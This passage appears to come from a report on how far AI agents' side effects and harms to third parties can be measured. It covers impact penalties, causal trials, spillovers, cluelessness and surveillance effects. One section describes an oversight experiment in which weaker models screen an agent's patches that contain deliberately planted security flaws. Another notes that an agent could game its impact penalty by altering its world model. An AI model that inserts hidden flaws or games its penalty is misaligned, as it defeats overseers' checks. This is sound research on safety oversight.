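where r₁ is its own reward and s′ is the state it leaves behind. Each V is a value function, which gives the total reward that someone with particular goals and abilities could expect from that state, and P(V) is its probability. The caring coefficients α₁ and α₂ set the weight on the agent's own reward and on other people's prospects.

The paper shows the effect of caring about another agent's reward in a gridworld where two agents need the same key to enter a factory. In the version where both act at the same time, a selfish first agent leaves with the key and scores −24, while the other scores −123. If the first agent returns the key, it scores −25 and the other scores −33. Returning the key loses the first agent 1 point and saves the other 90, so the first agent does it once its weight on the other's reward exceeds 1/90 of the weight on its own. If it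 weights the other's reward more than its own, it lets the other use the key first, and then it scores −33 and the other scores −25.

A measure of the agent's own abilities could give little or no penalty for keeping the key, since an agent with the key can still enter the factory. The considerate agent returns it because it estimates what the other agent needs.

For this estimate, the basic formula requires only a probability distribution over value functions, not the number of people affected or their names. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest that designers might obtain the distribution by watching the environment, simulating it or asking many people, but they did not try to build a realistic one. They warn that a wrong distribution can make a harmful policy look beneficial. Comparing people's rewards is also difficult because they may be on different scales.

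The agent needs more specific information if it gives particular people different weights. In another example, three agents want to reach an exit. The second has a garden on the shortest path and loses 20 points if anyone walks through it. If the first agent gives the second no weight, it walks through the garden. With a weight of 1, it goes around. With a weight of 10, it spends 50 points on a fence, which forces the third agent to take the longer path too. To make these choices, the first agent has to know where the garden is, how much its owner minds and who else will come past.

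The budgeting company could apply the measure using averages. Suppose a missed payment leaves the household, on average, $200 worse off and the landlord $50 worse off. The new version raises the probability of a missed payment by 0.1 percentage points, so its expected harm is 0.001 × $250 = $0.25 per household, or $125,000 across the 500,000 households in the new group. The company can weigh this against the new version's benefits without looking at individual households' records.

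An assistant that tailors its advice to one family would instead need an estimate for that family. In either case, including the landlord's loss requires information about a third party, though an average may be enough.

An agent may find it easier to learn what people consider high-impact than to learn everything they value. Naiff and Goel argue that people who disagree about whether an invasion is good will still agree that it has a large impact. An agent could then avoid any action that anyone would consider high-impact, without resolving whether the action is good. It would need to know less about people's values, but would be more likely to avoid beneficial actions too.

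### Adjusting the penalty after harm occurs

All these methods require designers to choose how much weight to put on the penalty or on other people. If a penalty's weight is too high, the agent does nothing, and if it is too low, the agent causes harm. A common approach is to start with a high weight and reduce it until the agent becomes useful, but *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers* warns that a single reduction may take the agent from doing nothing to causing harm.

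Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, replaced the fixed weight with one that changes as results come in. Several overseers, such as smaller AI models, score each action the agent is considering. The agent then chooses the action with the highest value of

U(s, a) − λ × Σ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

where U is the agent's own score for the action, qᵢ is the score from overseer i, and a₀ is a cautious default action. The penalty has the same structure as attainable utility preservation, but the overseers' scores can represent anything, including concerns about people. After each action, the system observes the loss ℓ, a number from 0 for no harm to 1, and updates the weight:

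new λ = λ + η × (ℓ − α)

The target α is the average loss the designers will accept, and η controls the size of the adjustment. Suppose α is 5%, η is 0.1, and each action either causes a violation or does not. A violation raises the weight by 0.095, and a harmless action lowers it by 0.005, so 19 harmless actions offset one violation.

Overman and Bayati proved that the average loss after t + 1 actions is at most α plus a constant divided by t + 1. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the situations the agent faces, but it requires the default action to be harmless and the overseers to give every other action a score that differs from the default's.

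In one experiment, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three patches for each of 300 real software problems. The most thorough patch had a 50% chance of containing a deliberate security flaw. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed each patch alongside four random files from the project. Always choosing the most thorough patch let through flaws in 55.0% of cases. With a target flaw rate of 5%, the actual rate was 5.0%, and with a target of 20% it was 17.0%. Reducing flaws also made the agent less useful. At the 5% target, 14.3% of the chosen patches solved the problem, compared with 29.0% for the most thorough patches and 12.0% for the cautious default.

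The method needs a report of the harm from each action, but not a complete model of the world. In the software experiment, the researchers knew which patches contained flaws because they had arranged for the agent to insert them. A budgeting company would have to wait to see whether a family paid the rent. The guarantee still holds if the reports arrive after a limited delay, and it also allows for random errors in them that average out to zero.

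Systematic undercounting, however, hides some of the harm, so if one in five missed payments goes unrecorded, keeping the recorded rate at 1.0% allows a true rate of 1.25%. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that reports of harm are often sparse or come from fallible judges. They also caution that controlling an average rate does not work well for extremely rare catastrophes.

### Learning preferences from a room or a question

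An agent can learn something about people's preferences without watching them act. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) noted in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* that people have usually arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. If a robot enters a room where someone has been living and finds a fragile vase intact in the middle of the floor, the person has probably been taking care not to break it.

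Their algorithm considers possible sets of preferences, θ. For each one, it calculates the probability p(s₀ | θ) that a person with those preferences would have left the room in its current state, s₀, by adding up the probabilities of all the courses of action that could have led there. It then chooses the θ that makes the observed state most probable.

In one gridworld, a toy train runs on batteries. There were two spare batteries before the person acted, but the robot finds only one, and the train is running. It infers that the person wants the train to run, so it inserts the remaining battery when the train needs it. Under relative reachability, the robot is penalized for using up the battery, so it lets the train stop unless the task reward explicitly includes keeping it running.

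The method fails when people have never had to avoid a harm. When the robot knew where the person had started, and a vase stood on the robot's route but far from the person's, the robot couldn't infer from the intact vase whether the person cared about it, and broke it. When any starting point was possible, the algorithm also considered routes on which the person might have broken the vase. Similarly, if no lender has ever offered a family a high-interest loan, the absence of such loans from its bank account is weak evidence of the family's preferences.

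The robot needs only one observation of the room, but it must already know how the world works and which features could matter. Shah and colleagues supplied both by hand. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) uses more observation, giving a household agent several recordings of a person's past behaviour, such as first-person videos, to work out how that person would want it to carry out an ambiguous instruction like preparing an apple. Even a single observation may compromise privacy, since the state of an empty room can reveal a lot about the people who live there.

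An agent can also ask the user which features of the world it may change. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh) divides features into those the agent knows it may change, those it knows it must not change, and those it is unsure about. The agent leaves the third group alone until the user gives permission.

In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch as quickly as possible. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet. Other routes require opening a door, and some also require moving one of two boxes. The robot works out its best route assuming it may change everything it is unsure about, then assuming the carpet is off limits, then assuming other combinations of things are off limits. None of these routes involves a third box or another door, so the robot has no reason to ask about them.

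If the robot may ask about only a few features, it chooses the question with the smallest worst-case regret. Suppose a budgeting assistant can ask one question. Permission to delay a card payment would save the family $40, and permission to use savings would save $30. If it asks about the card, the worst case is that the family would have allowed only the use of savings, and it misses out on $30. If it asks about savings, it could miss out on $40, so it should ask about the card.

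A later paper by Zhang, Durfee and Singh, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, covers cases where the agent knows of no safe plan. The agent tries to ask about as few side effects as possible before finding a safe plan or proving that none exists.

Asking the user questions reduces how much the agent needs to learn about them, but in the 2018 method the agent must already have a complete model of how its actions affect the world. An effect the user permits may also be unacceptable to others. For example, a tenant might agree to delay the rent without knowing that the landlord needs it for a mortgage payment.

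### When the agent sees only part of the state

Most of these methods assume that the agent can observe everything relevant. If two states produce the same observations now and later, any penalty calculated from those observations will be the same for both. The assistant can't see the savings a grandmother spends on a family's rent, so they would never count towards its penalty.

A permanent change can also look reversible. A family misses the rent in July, and by August its balance is back to normal. The assistant concludes from the balance that it can still reach the earlier state, but the landlord has decided not to renew the lease.

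The baseline becomes less reliable too, because the agent has to predict it from an incomplete model. One open problem Naiff and Goel list is how impact measures behave as an agent learns more about the world, since the revised model may change what counts as a large impact. They add that an agent could lower its penalty by changing its model so that its actions appear harmless, which goes further than the incentive to avoid evidence.

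More detailed observation doesn't always help. In a chaotic environment, even a small movement can eventually change the weather, so an agent that tracks every detail may find that all its actions have a large impact. According to *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers*, Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein advised in 2017 against describing the world to an agent in too much detail. For example, a system that forecasts online sales would do better to use broad totals than to model each customer. The paper warns, however, that small disturbances can still affect the broader features.

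Naiff and Goel describe one of Armstrong and Levinstein's proposals, which would compare billions of coarse features of the world, such as the air pressure in Dhaka. A capable enough agent could estimate many of these features instead of measuring them. The monthly rate of missed rent is a similarly coarse feature, but it is a net figure, so help to some families can mask harm to others.

| Measure or method | What the agent must see or model | Harms it can miss |
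|---|---|---|
| Relative reachability | The whole state, every possible state, the routes between them and the result of doing nothing | Harms that leave the agent's own options open |
| Attainable utility preservation | The relevant state, its own ability to pursue other goals and the result of doing nothing | Harms that don't affect those abilities, or that others carry out for it |
| Future tasks | Possible future tasks and what would have happened since the start without it | Harms that don't hinder any of those tasks |
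| Considerate agent | The likely goals and abilities of the people affected | Harms to people whom its estimates omit or misjudge |
| Calibrated conservatism | Overseers' scores, a harmless default and the loss after each action | Unrecorded harms and very rare catastrophes |
| Preferences from the state | The state people have left, how the world works and which features may matter | Harms that people never had to avoid |
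| Selective querying | A full model of its actions and the user's answers | Harms to others that the user permits or doesn't know about |

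## Would watching everyone reveal what the agent caused?

Suppose the budgeting company could see everything about its million households, including their income, spending, conversations and rent. On 1 June it moves all of them from the old version of the assistant to the new one, and missed rent payments rise from 10,000 in May to 11,000 in June. The company knows who missed the rent in June, but not how many would have missed it with the old version, because nobody used the old version that month. The May figure is a poor estimate of that number if rents went up on 1 June or parents had to start paying for summer childcare.

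### Why before-and-after records mislead

A dispute over Wikipedia traffic shows that people can disagree about a cause even when they have detailed counts of what happened. In June 2013, the press began publishing documents that Edward Snowden had leaked about the US government's online surveillance. In *Chilling Effects*, Penney (2016) asked whether the news had put people off reading about terrorism on Wikipedia. A chilling effect occurs when people avoid lawful activities because they fear the consequences of being watched.

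Penney counted monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014 for 48 Wikipedia articles on topics such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks. The articles drew more than 81 million views, and the average fell from about 2.78 million a month before the revelations to 2.25 million afterward. But traffic might have been falling anyway. The Signpost's *The chilling effect of surveillance on Wikipedia readers* (2017) points out that the data covered only desktop computers, while readers were moving to phones.

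Penney therefore fitted one straight line to the months before June 2013 and another to the months after, using the equation

views in month t = β₀ + β₁ × t + β₂ × (1 if after the revelations) + β₃ × (months since the revelations) + error

Here β₁ is the trend before the revelations, β₂ is the sudden change when they came out, and β₃ is any change in the trend afterwards. The sudden change was a drop of 995,085 views, about a third of May's total, and the trend did not change significantly afterwards.

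One of the 48 articles, the one on Hamas, had a large influence on this result. It drew 928,533 views in November 2012 and 1,220,490 in July 2014, when there was fighting in Gaza, compared with an average of about 72,000 in other months. When Penney left it out, the sudden drop shrank to just under a quarter, but the trend now changed from a gain of 41,421 views a month before the drop to a loss of 26,092 a month after it.

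The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, had already sued the National Security Agency over its surveillance when the study appeared, and Penney later submitted a similar analysis in the case. The Justice Department hired the statistician Alan Salzberg to respond. Salzberg (2019), in *Second Declaration of Dr. Alan J. Salzberg*, objected that views had peaked in April, so the fall began before the revelations. The Boston Marathon bombing may explain the April peak. Salzberg also argued that views of Penney's comparison articles had not risen and fallen with views of the 48 before June 2013, so they were a poor guide to what would have happened without Snowden. Page views up to 2018 showed no long-term decline, which is evidence against a permanent effect but not against a temporary one.

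Salzberg was working for one side of the lawsuit, but the April peak is a serious problem for Penney's conclusion. More detailed logs might not have resolved the dispute, because it was about how many people would have read the articles if the leak had never happened. Penney acknowledged that a true control group was impossible, since online surveillance could affect everyone.

Comparing different households in the same month avoids the problem of changing seasons, but it can also mislead if households choose their own version. Suppose 200,000 of the million households have irregular pay and miss the rent 3% of the time, and the other 800,000 have steady pay and miss it 0.5% of the time. The new version makes no difference to anyone, but it appeals to people with money worries. Half of all households choose it, including 150,000 of those with irregular pay. The new version then looks harmful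 because its users miss 6,250 payments (1.25%) while the other half miss 3,750 (0.75%), but the difference comes entirely from which households chose it.

If the company knows which households have irregular pay, it can compare households with similar pay patterns, and the difference disappears. But other things, such as a divorce or an illness, may also lead a household both to choose the new version and to miss the rent. The company would have to record all of them, and it could never be sure that it had recorded every one.

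### How chance can replace detail

Random assignment removes the need to record those reasons. A coin toss takes no account of pay, illness or divorce, so in large groups these things are spread almost equally between the two versions, including the ones nobody thought to measure. Let A be 1 for households with the new version and 0 for those with the old one, and let Y be 1 if a household misses the rent. If chance alone determines A, then

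average of Y1 − average of Y0 = average of Y when A is 1 − average of Y when A is 0

The left side is the average impact on all million households, which depends on outcomes that nobody can observe, while the right side uses only outcomes that occurred. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine its value. The formula shows that the average impact is identifiable from a trial.

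The company therefore needs to record only which version each household got and whether it missed the rent. With 500,000 households in each group, the difference of 0.1 percentage points has a 95% margin of error of about 0.04 percentage points. If all million households switched, the new version would add between about 600 and 1,400 missed payments. Knowing more about each household could reduce the margin of error, but the trial would still estimate the same average effect.

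### What a perfect trial leaves open

Suppose the trial's rates are exactly right, so that 10,000 of the million households would miss the rent with the old version and 11,000 with the new one. The new version adds 1,000 missed payments overall, but the number of households it pushes into missing the rent could be much larger. All three of these cases fit the trial's results:

| Households the new version pushes into missing the rent | Households it saves from missing the rent | Households that miss the rent with either version |
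|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| 6,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 11,000 | 10,000 | 0 |

Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, derived the narrowest possible range for the share of people a change harms. Let p₀ be the rate of missed payments with the old version and p₁ the rate with the new one. Then

smallest share harmed = the larger of p₁ − p₀ and 0

largest share harmed = the smaller of p₁ and 1 − p₀

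The share of households that the new version harms is at least the net increase, p₁ − p₀. Each of these households misses the rent with the new version and would have paid with the old one, so the share is also at most p₁ and at most 1 − p₀. With p₀ at 1.0% and p₁ at 1.1%, the share is between 0.1% and 1.1%, or between 1,000 and 11,000 households.

More participants or better bank records would not narrow this range, because it would remain even if the company knew both rates perfectly. Kallus proved that the share harmed is identifiable only in special cases. For example, if nobody would miss the rent with the old version, the new version must have caused every missed payment.

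The range would be far wider without random assignment. Gabriel, Sachs and Jensen (2023), in *Sharp symbolic nonparametric bounds for measures of benefit*, worked out what observation can establish when unrecorded factors may affect both people's choice of treatment and their outcome. Suppose the rates of 1.0% and 1.1% came from households that had chosen their own version, half choosing each. Any of the 495,000 households that kept the old version and paid their rent might have missed it with the new one, and any of the 5,500 that missed it with the new version might have paid with the old one. The new version could then harm anywhere from 0 to 500,500 households. Assigning each household's version by coin toss narrows the range to between 1,000 and 11,000 without recording anything more about anyone.

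### When personal details narrow the range

Kallus also showed that the range can shrink if researchers know something about the people in the trial. They calculate the smallest and largest numbers for each type of person separately and then add them up. Suppose the company knows which households have irregular pay, and the trial's results imply these totals for the full million:

| Type of household | Number | Missed payments, old version | Missed payments, new version | Fewest harmed | Most harmed |
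|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady pay | 800,000 | 4,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Irregular pay | 200,000 | 6,000 | 9,000 | 3,000 | 9,000 |
| All | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 11,000 | 3,000 | 11,000 |

The smallest possible number harmed rises from 1,000 to 3,000, because gains among households with steady pay no longer hide losses among those with irregular pay. The company can also give the new version only to households with steady pay. It can then expect 8,000 missed payments in total, 2,000 fewer than if everyone kept the old version. This is a good reason to collect more data, though the company needs only one yes-or-no fact about each household.

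The largest possible number is still 11,000, and reducing it requires much more intrusive information. The company would have to find households that would probably miss the rent with either version. Suppose it could identify 5,000 households with a 90% chance of missing the rent under each version. At most 10% of them would have paid with the old version, so the new one could harm no more than 500 of them, compared with the 4,500 the calculation must allow for without that information. The overall maximum would fall from 11,000 to 7,000. But to predict a missed payment with 90% confidence, the company might need to know that a tenant has just lost a job or gone into hospital.

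Kallus tried the method on a French trial of counselling for unemployed people, where the outcome was whether they found work within six months. Replacing private counselling with public counselling slightly raised the average employment rate. Without personal characteristics, the data were consistent with no harm to anyone. When Kallus included characteristics recorded before the trial, the minimum share of people harmed rose above zero, so some people must have lost out. The characteristics narrowed the range only modestly, however, and could not show which individuals the change would harm. Kallus suggests looking first at the groups whose average results get worse.

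### When one household's version affects another's rent

These calculations don't allow for families lending each other money. Such loans can spread the new version's effects from one household to another, and a trial can then miss most of the harm.

Suppose that if nobody had the new version, 0.9% of households would miss the rent. Having the new version raises a household's own rate by 0.1 percentage points. It also makes families borrow more from their neighbours, so a household whose neighbours all have it is 0.2 points more likely to miss the rent. In the trial, about half of everyone's neighbours have the new version, which adds 0.1 points to both groups. The company sees 1.0% with the old version and 1.1% with the new one, as before. But if it gave everyone the new version, the rate would rise from 0.9% to 1.2%. That is 3,000 more missed payments, three times as many as the simple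 comparison gives.

Spillovers can also make a version look better than it is. If the new version helps its users apply early for a limited hardship fund, they may take grants that households with the old version would otherwise have received. Both the first group's gain and the second group's loss would add to the new version's measured benefit, although the fund pays out the same total.

The usual remedy is to randomise whole groups. The company could give the new version to every household in some towns and to none in others, so that neighbours who lend to each other have the same version. Comparing the towns would then reveal the full difference between 0.9% and 1.2%. The company could also give the new version to different proportions of households in different towns, and see how missed payments among the remaining households change as the proportion rises.

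Randomising towns makes the estimate less precise, because households in one town have a lot in common. If a factory closes, many of them may miss the rent together. When each group has m members and the correlation between their outcomes is ρ, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of about

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 1,000 towns of 1,000 households and a correlation of 0.01, the factor is about 11, so a million households provide as much information as about 91,000 would in an ordinary trial. The margin of error rises from 0.04 to about 0.13 percentage points. The company could still detect an effect of 0.3 points, but not one of 0.1.

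This design requires the company to know which town each household lives in, but not who borrows from whom. It will miss some spillovers, such as money that a family sends to relatives elsewhere. A detailed map of people's loans would produce better groups, but people would lose much more privacy. And if the assistant became so common that it changed rents across the whole country, the company would have no unaffected town to use for comparison.

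### Effects too distant to observe

Every trial also ends, while the consequences of an action may continue for centuries. Philosophers call the resulting problem cluelessness. James Lenman's version, published in 2000, is an objection to consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an action depends on its consequences. MIT's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* sets out his argument, which starts from actions that affect which people will exist. Such actions typically have vast consequences that nobody can trace. Many important actions are of this kind, and a great many trivial ones lead to actions of this kind, so the consequences anyone can foresee are a tiny fraction of the total.

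In *Cluelessness*, Greaves gives the example of helping an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, and some of them will conceive a child that day. Even a small delay means a different sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born, and everything that child does is a consequence of helping the old lady.

Greaves rejects the reply that an action's effects fade over time, because the number of people whose existence depends on the action grows with each generation. Another reply is that the good and bad effects cancel out, but random effects rarely cancel completely. If each effect adds or subtracts one unit with equal probability, the expected size of the total grows with the square root of the number of effects, reaching about 800 units after a million effects. Greaves concludes that nobody can be much more than 50% confident that one action will turn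 out better than another.

Greaves argues that this need not stop anyone from making decisions. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which leaving her there does. These possibilities cancel out, so the expected value of helping depends only on the effects one can foresee. Greaves calls cases like this simple cluelessness.

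The argument relies on a principle of indifference, under which people should give two possibilities equal probability if they have no more reason to believe one than the other. Lenman rejects the principle, and in its general form it does lead to contradictions. If all you know about a book is that its cover has a single colour, you could give red a probability of one half, because the cover is either red or not, or 1/n, because it could be any of n colours. Greaves answers that the principle needs restricting, and that people who abandoned it could not learn from medical trials either. But Greaves admits that nobody yet knows exactly how to restrict it.

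Complex cluelessness is harder to dismiss. It arises when there are real reasons to think that one action would have better distant effects than another, real reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them against each other. Greaves's example is giving out bednets to prevent malaria. Charity evaluators can estimate how many children's deaths the nets prevent. But preventing those deaths also changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. The two sets of arguments are not symmetrical, so there is no reason to give them equal weight.

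One response is that people should settle on the probabilities that seem best to them and act accordingly. Greaves explores another, in which a person keeps a set of probability estimates because the evidence does not favour any one of them. Suppose some estimates favour the first of two options and others favour the second. A lenient rule forbids an option only if every estimate favours an alternative, so it permits both. A strict rule forbids an option if any estimate favours an alternative, so it permits neither.

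*The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* (2019) argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, so cluelessness is a bigger problem than Greaves thinks. Dorsey (2012) defends consequentialism in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, arguing that cluelessness should trouble it no more than scepticism troubles belief in an external world. A reply that shares Lenman's title, *Consequentialism and Cluelessness*, argues that ordinary judgements of expected value survive. It also argues that what matters is a separate question from whether anyone can reliably track it, so consequences could matter even if an agent could not discover them.

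No realistic amount of surveillance would remove simple cluelessness. Even an agent that observes everyone alive today can't trace the effects of a few seconds' delay through generations of births, and if Greaves is right, it doesn't need to. Evidence can help more with complex cluelessness. Suppose families that pay their rent on time can stay near their schools and jobs, but reliable tenants also encourage landlords to raise rents. Studies of rents over many years would help the company weigh these effects. Reading a million families' messages this month would help far less, because the messages don't show how the housing market will respond in the long term.

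### When watching changes what people do

Monitoring itself affects people. If households behave differently because they know the company is watching, its records partly reflect the monitoring.

The Signpost reports that research on Google found a 5% fall in searches for sensitive terms after the Snowden revelations. Like Penney's study, that research compared traffic before and after, so it shares some of the same weaknesses. Penney also asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid the 48 topics if they knew the government was monitoring the internet. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), slightly below the middle, which hardly suggests that most people would stop reading.

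An experiment can isolate the effect better. For *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (2026), Festic, Büchi and colleagues contacted 827 Swiss internet users 19 times over six weeks. Each time, they randomly showed each participant either a notification and news article about the tracking of people's data or a pair on the same general topic that did not mention it. For example, one article described women deleting period-tracking apps because they feared others could use the data against them, and its counterpart reported a new ban on abortion in some US states.

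People's comfort with sharing an opinion online fell by 0.17 points on a five-point scale after they read about tracking. The odds of feeling comfortable fell by 13% for searching for information on the topic and by 23% for disclosing personal information. These effects are small and mostly on self-reported comfort. The experiment changed only what participants read, not how closely anyone was watching them. People who happened to receive more of the articles over the six weeks were less comfortable searching, but not significantly less comfortable sharing opinions or disclosing information.

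Other researchers have looked for such effects and not found them. *How we browse* (2021) recorded people's web browsing with a program they had agreed to install. The researchers expected any change in behaviour to be greatest at the start, when participants were most aware of the program, but participants' level of activity showed no sign of this. Only 2 of 31 participants said they had altered their behaviour. But the method would miss a change that lasted for the whole study, and people who mind being watched may never have signed up. Festic and colleagues also cite an experiment with 500 mostly female Austrian students, in which teaching them about data collection had no significant effect on what they did online.

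How people respond to being watched probably depends on who is watching and what they fear will happen. *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* compared several situations and found the greatest chilling effects from government surveillance and from legal notices that people received personally. Saha (2025), in *The Risks of the 'Observer Effect' from Being Watched by AI*, describes a study in which some participants posted less and expressed fewer emotions on social media once they knew researchers were monitoring them. Saha warns that users of AI chatbots may become similarly guarded.

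*Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (2026) provides some evidence of this. It found that people who shared a chatbot account changed their tone and left out sensitive details when they expected others to see their conversations. Monitoring meant to detect harm could therefore cause some, because a family that hides a debt from the budgeting assistant to keep others from seeing it will get worse advice.

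If the company monitors both groups in its trial equally, the comparison still shows the new version's average effect on households that know about the monitoring. That effect may not be the same once the monitoring stops. To find out, the company could randomise the monitoring as well as the version. Suppose it divides the million households into four groups of 250,000, tells two of them that it is reading their bank records, and gets these rates of missed payments:

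| Version | Households that know the company is monitoring them | Households without monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Old | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| New | 0.9% | 1.1% |

Families who know that the company can see their accounts may pay the rent before anything else, so the new version does no harm on average while they are monitored. A company that looked only at monitored households would conclude that the new version was safe, but it would start causing additional missed payments once the monitoring ended. To fill in the last column, the company needs a measure that does not depend on the monitoring, such as a short survey of all four groups after the trial about whether they missed the rent.

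## What can be learned from volunteers, totals and complaints?

A survey at the end of the trial covers only the households that choose to answer it. The company could instead follow a smaller group of volunteers closely, use totals that don't identify anyone, or wait for people to complain. All of these require much less observation than watching a million households, but they miss different harms.

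### How many volunteers a study needs

Volunteers can agree to provide information a company couldn't properly collect from everyone, such as full bank records or answers to a weekly interview. The number of volunteers a study needs depends mostly on how common the harm is and how much the new version changes that.

Researchers often plan a trial to have 80% power at the 5% level. If the two versions differ by the expected amount, the trial then has an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If they don't differ at all, it has a 5% chance of reporting a difference anyway. For rates p₀ and p₁, the number of households needed in each group is about

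n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. Telling 1.0% from 1.1% takes about 163,000 households per group, or nearly a third of the assistant's users in total. Telling 1% from 2% takes only about 2,300 per group. In a panel of 5,000 volunteers, half with each version, the company would expect 25 missed payments in the old group and 27 or 28 in the new one, which is far too small a difference to distinguish from chance.

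A small panel can be enough if the company knows which households to study. Suppose again that the new version raises the rate of missed payments from 3% to 4.5% among households with irregular pay. The company could detect that increase with about 2,500 such households per group.

Volunteers can also give a score instead of a yes or no, for example by rating their stress about money. To detect a difference of d standard deviations between two average scores, a study needs about 15.7/d² people per group, so a difference of 0.2 standard deviations requires about 390 per group.

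### Four weeks with ChatGPT

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied how ChatGPT affects people's emotional well-being by running a trial with volunteers and analyzing ordinary use of the chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports the trial, and *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025) covers both studies.

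The researchers recruited 2,539 people for the trial, and 981 completed it. Participants agreed to let the researchers analyse their conversations, and received $100 for finishing. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text only, a voice with an engaging personality, or a voice with a more distant, professional one, and to discuss personal topics, practical topics, or whatever they liked. This made nine groups of about 109 people each. Participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days and answered questionnaires about loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use of the chatbot.

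In a revised summary of the results, Fang and colleagues report no significant effects from the assigned versions or topics. Participants were less lonely after four weeks but also socialised less. Neither change can be attributed to ChatGPT, because every participant used it. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, included a group that played word games instead of using a chatbot, and found no significant effect on loneliness or social health. But with 183 participants, their trial had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was about 0.4 standard deviations or larger.

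People who chose to use ChatGPT more had worse outcomes. The tenth who used it most socialised less by the end and became more emotionally dependent. But people who socialised least at the start also tended to use the chatbot slightly more, so isolation may have partly caused the heavy use. Phang and colleagues also reported that voice users did better than text users after adjusting for time spent with the chatbot. This is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of the randomly assigned groups, because participants decided how long to talk after they knew which version they had. Adjusting for time can therefore bring back the self-selection that random assignment removes.

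For the analysis of ordinary use, a language model labelled more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotional involvement, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name. Nobody read the conversations, and the researchers kept only the labels. But they linked the labels to account identifiers to follow changes over time, so OpenAI still held a record of how emotional each person's conversations were.

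The researchers compared a random sample of voice users with "power users", who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's advanced voice mode on at least one day. Even most power users rarely or never triggered most of the labels, but a small number triggered them in more than half of their conversations. Phang and colleagues warn that effects on so few people may disappear in an average. A trial may also not include such people. If one user in a thousand suffers serious harm, a random sample of 981 users has a 37% chance of containing none of them.

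Judging by the two studies together, people who want an emotional conversation probably choose voice. In ordinary use, most signs of emotional involvement appeared 3 to 10 times as often in voice conversations as in text, which alone would have suggested that voice makes conversations more emotional. But when the researchers assigned voice at random, they found no clear evidence that it did.

The traffic data also didn't include outcomes outside the chat, such as loneliness, and couldn't show whether someone's conversations had become more emotional because of the chatbot or because of something else, such as a bereavement. The trial measured loneliness, but it paid people to use ChatGPT every day, often on topics they hadn't chosen. Phang and colleagues decided against experimenting on ordinary users because they believed people should agree to any experiment on their emotional well-being.

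### Asking people what happened to them

Interviews can cover what happens after a conversation ends. Anthropic (2026) acknowledged in its June economic report that it had been unable to see the impact of its Claude models outside user sessions. It had begun surveying users that April.

In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to an interview conducted by a version of Claude, and 80,508 people in 159 countries took part within a week. *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 81% said AI had taken a step towards what they wanted from it. It also reports that 17% raised the concern that AI weakens people's thinking, and about half of those had seen it happen. Educators were at least two and a half times as likely as the average interviewee to have seen it, presumably in their students. One user in South Korea described losing a friend after confiding in Claude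 instead of repairing the strained friendship.

The students and the friend may have been third parties, and the company learned about them without observing them. But its evidence about cause and effect is an interviewee's opinion. The South Korean user, for example, can't know whether the friendship would have survived without Claude.

Anthropic points out that the interviewees were active users who had found Claude useful enough to keep using it, and that the interview asked about hopes before concerns. People who gave up on Claude after a bad experience were less likely to take part. The sample of 80,508 interviews makes random error tiny but does not reduce this bias.

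Volunteers also give up some privacy. For interviews after 23 March 2026, Anthropic says it may combine a person's answers with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude. It may also analyse their answers to several studies together.

### Who does not volunteer

Randomly assigning volunteers makes the two groups comparable with each other, but not with people who stayed out of the study. In the earlier example, the new version raises the rate of missed payments by 1.5 percentage points among the 20% of households with irregular pay and lowers it by 0.25 points among the rest, so the overall rate rises by 0.1 points.

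If families with irregular pay have less time for studies and make up only 10% of the volunteers, the average effect in the panel is

0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.25 = −0.075 points

A perfectly run trial on this panel would conclude that the new version prevents missed payments, when it actually causes them.

The company can correct this by estimating the effect separately for each type of household and weighting the results 20 to 80. It needs to know each volunteer's pay pattern, but for everyone else the overall proportion is enough. The correction fails if volunteers with irregular pay differ from other families with irregular pay, for instance by having relatives who can cover the rent.

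Dropouts can also bias a study. In the ChatGPT trial, 61% of recruits did not finish. If people upset by one version were more likely to quit, the remaining groups would no longer be comparable, even though people were assigned to them at random. The company also learns little about landlords from a panel of users unless it recruits landlords too.

### An app that kept few records

Totals can include people who would never volunteer. The NHS COVID-19 app, which the UK government launched in England and Wales in September 2020, shows how much researchers can estimate from totals. The app used Bluetooth to detect nearby users. When a user tested positive and agreed to share the result, it told their recent close contacts to quarantine.

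Each active phone sent a central server one packet of data a day, with no identifying information. Nothing linked one day's packet to the next, and the only location data was the postcode district the user had typed in. Kendall (2021) wrote in *Impact of NHS COVID 19 app* that this design left the evaluators with "very little data to work with".

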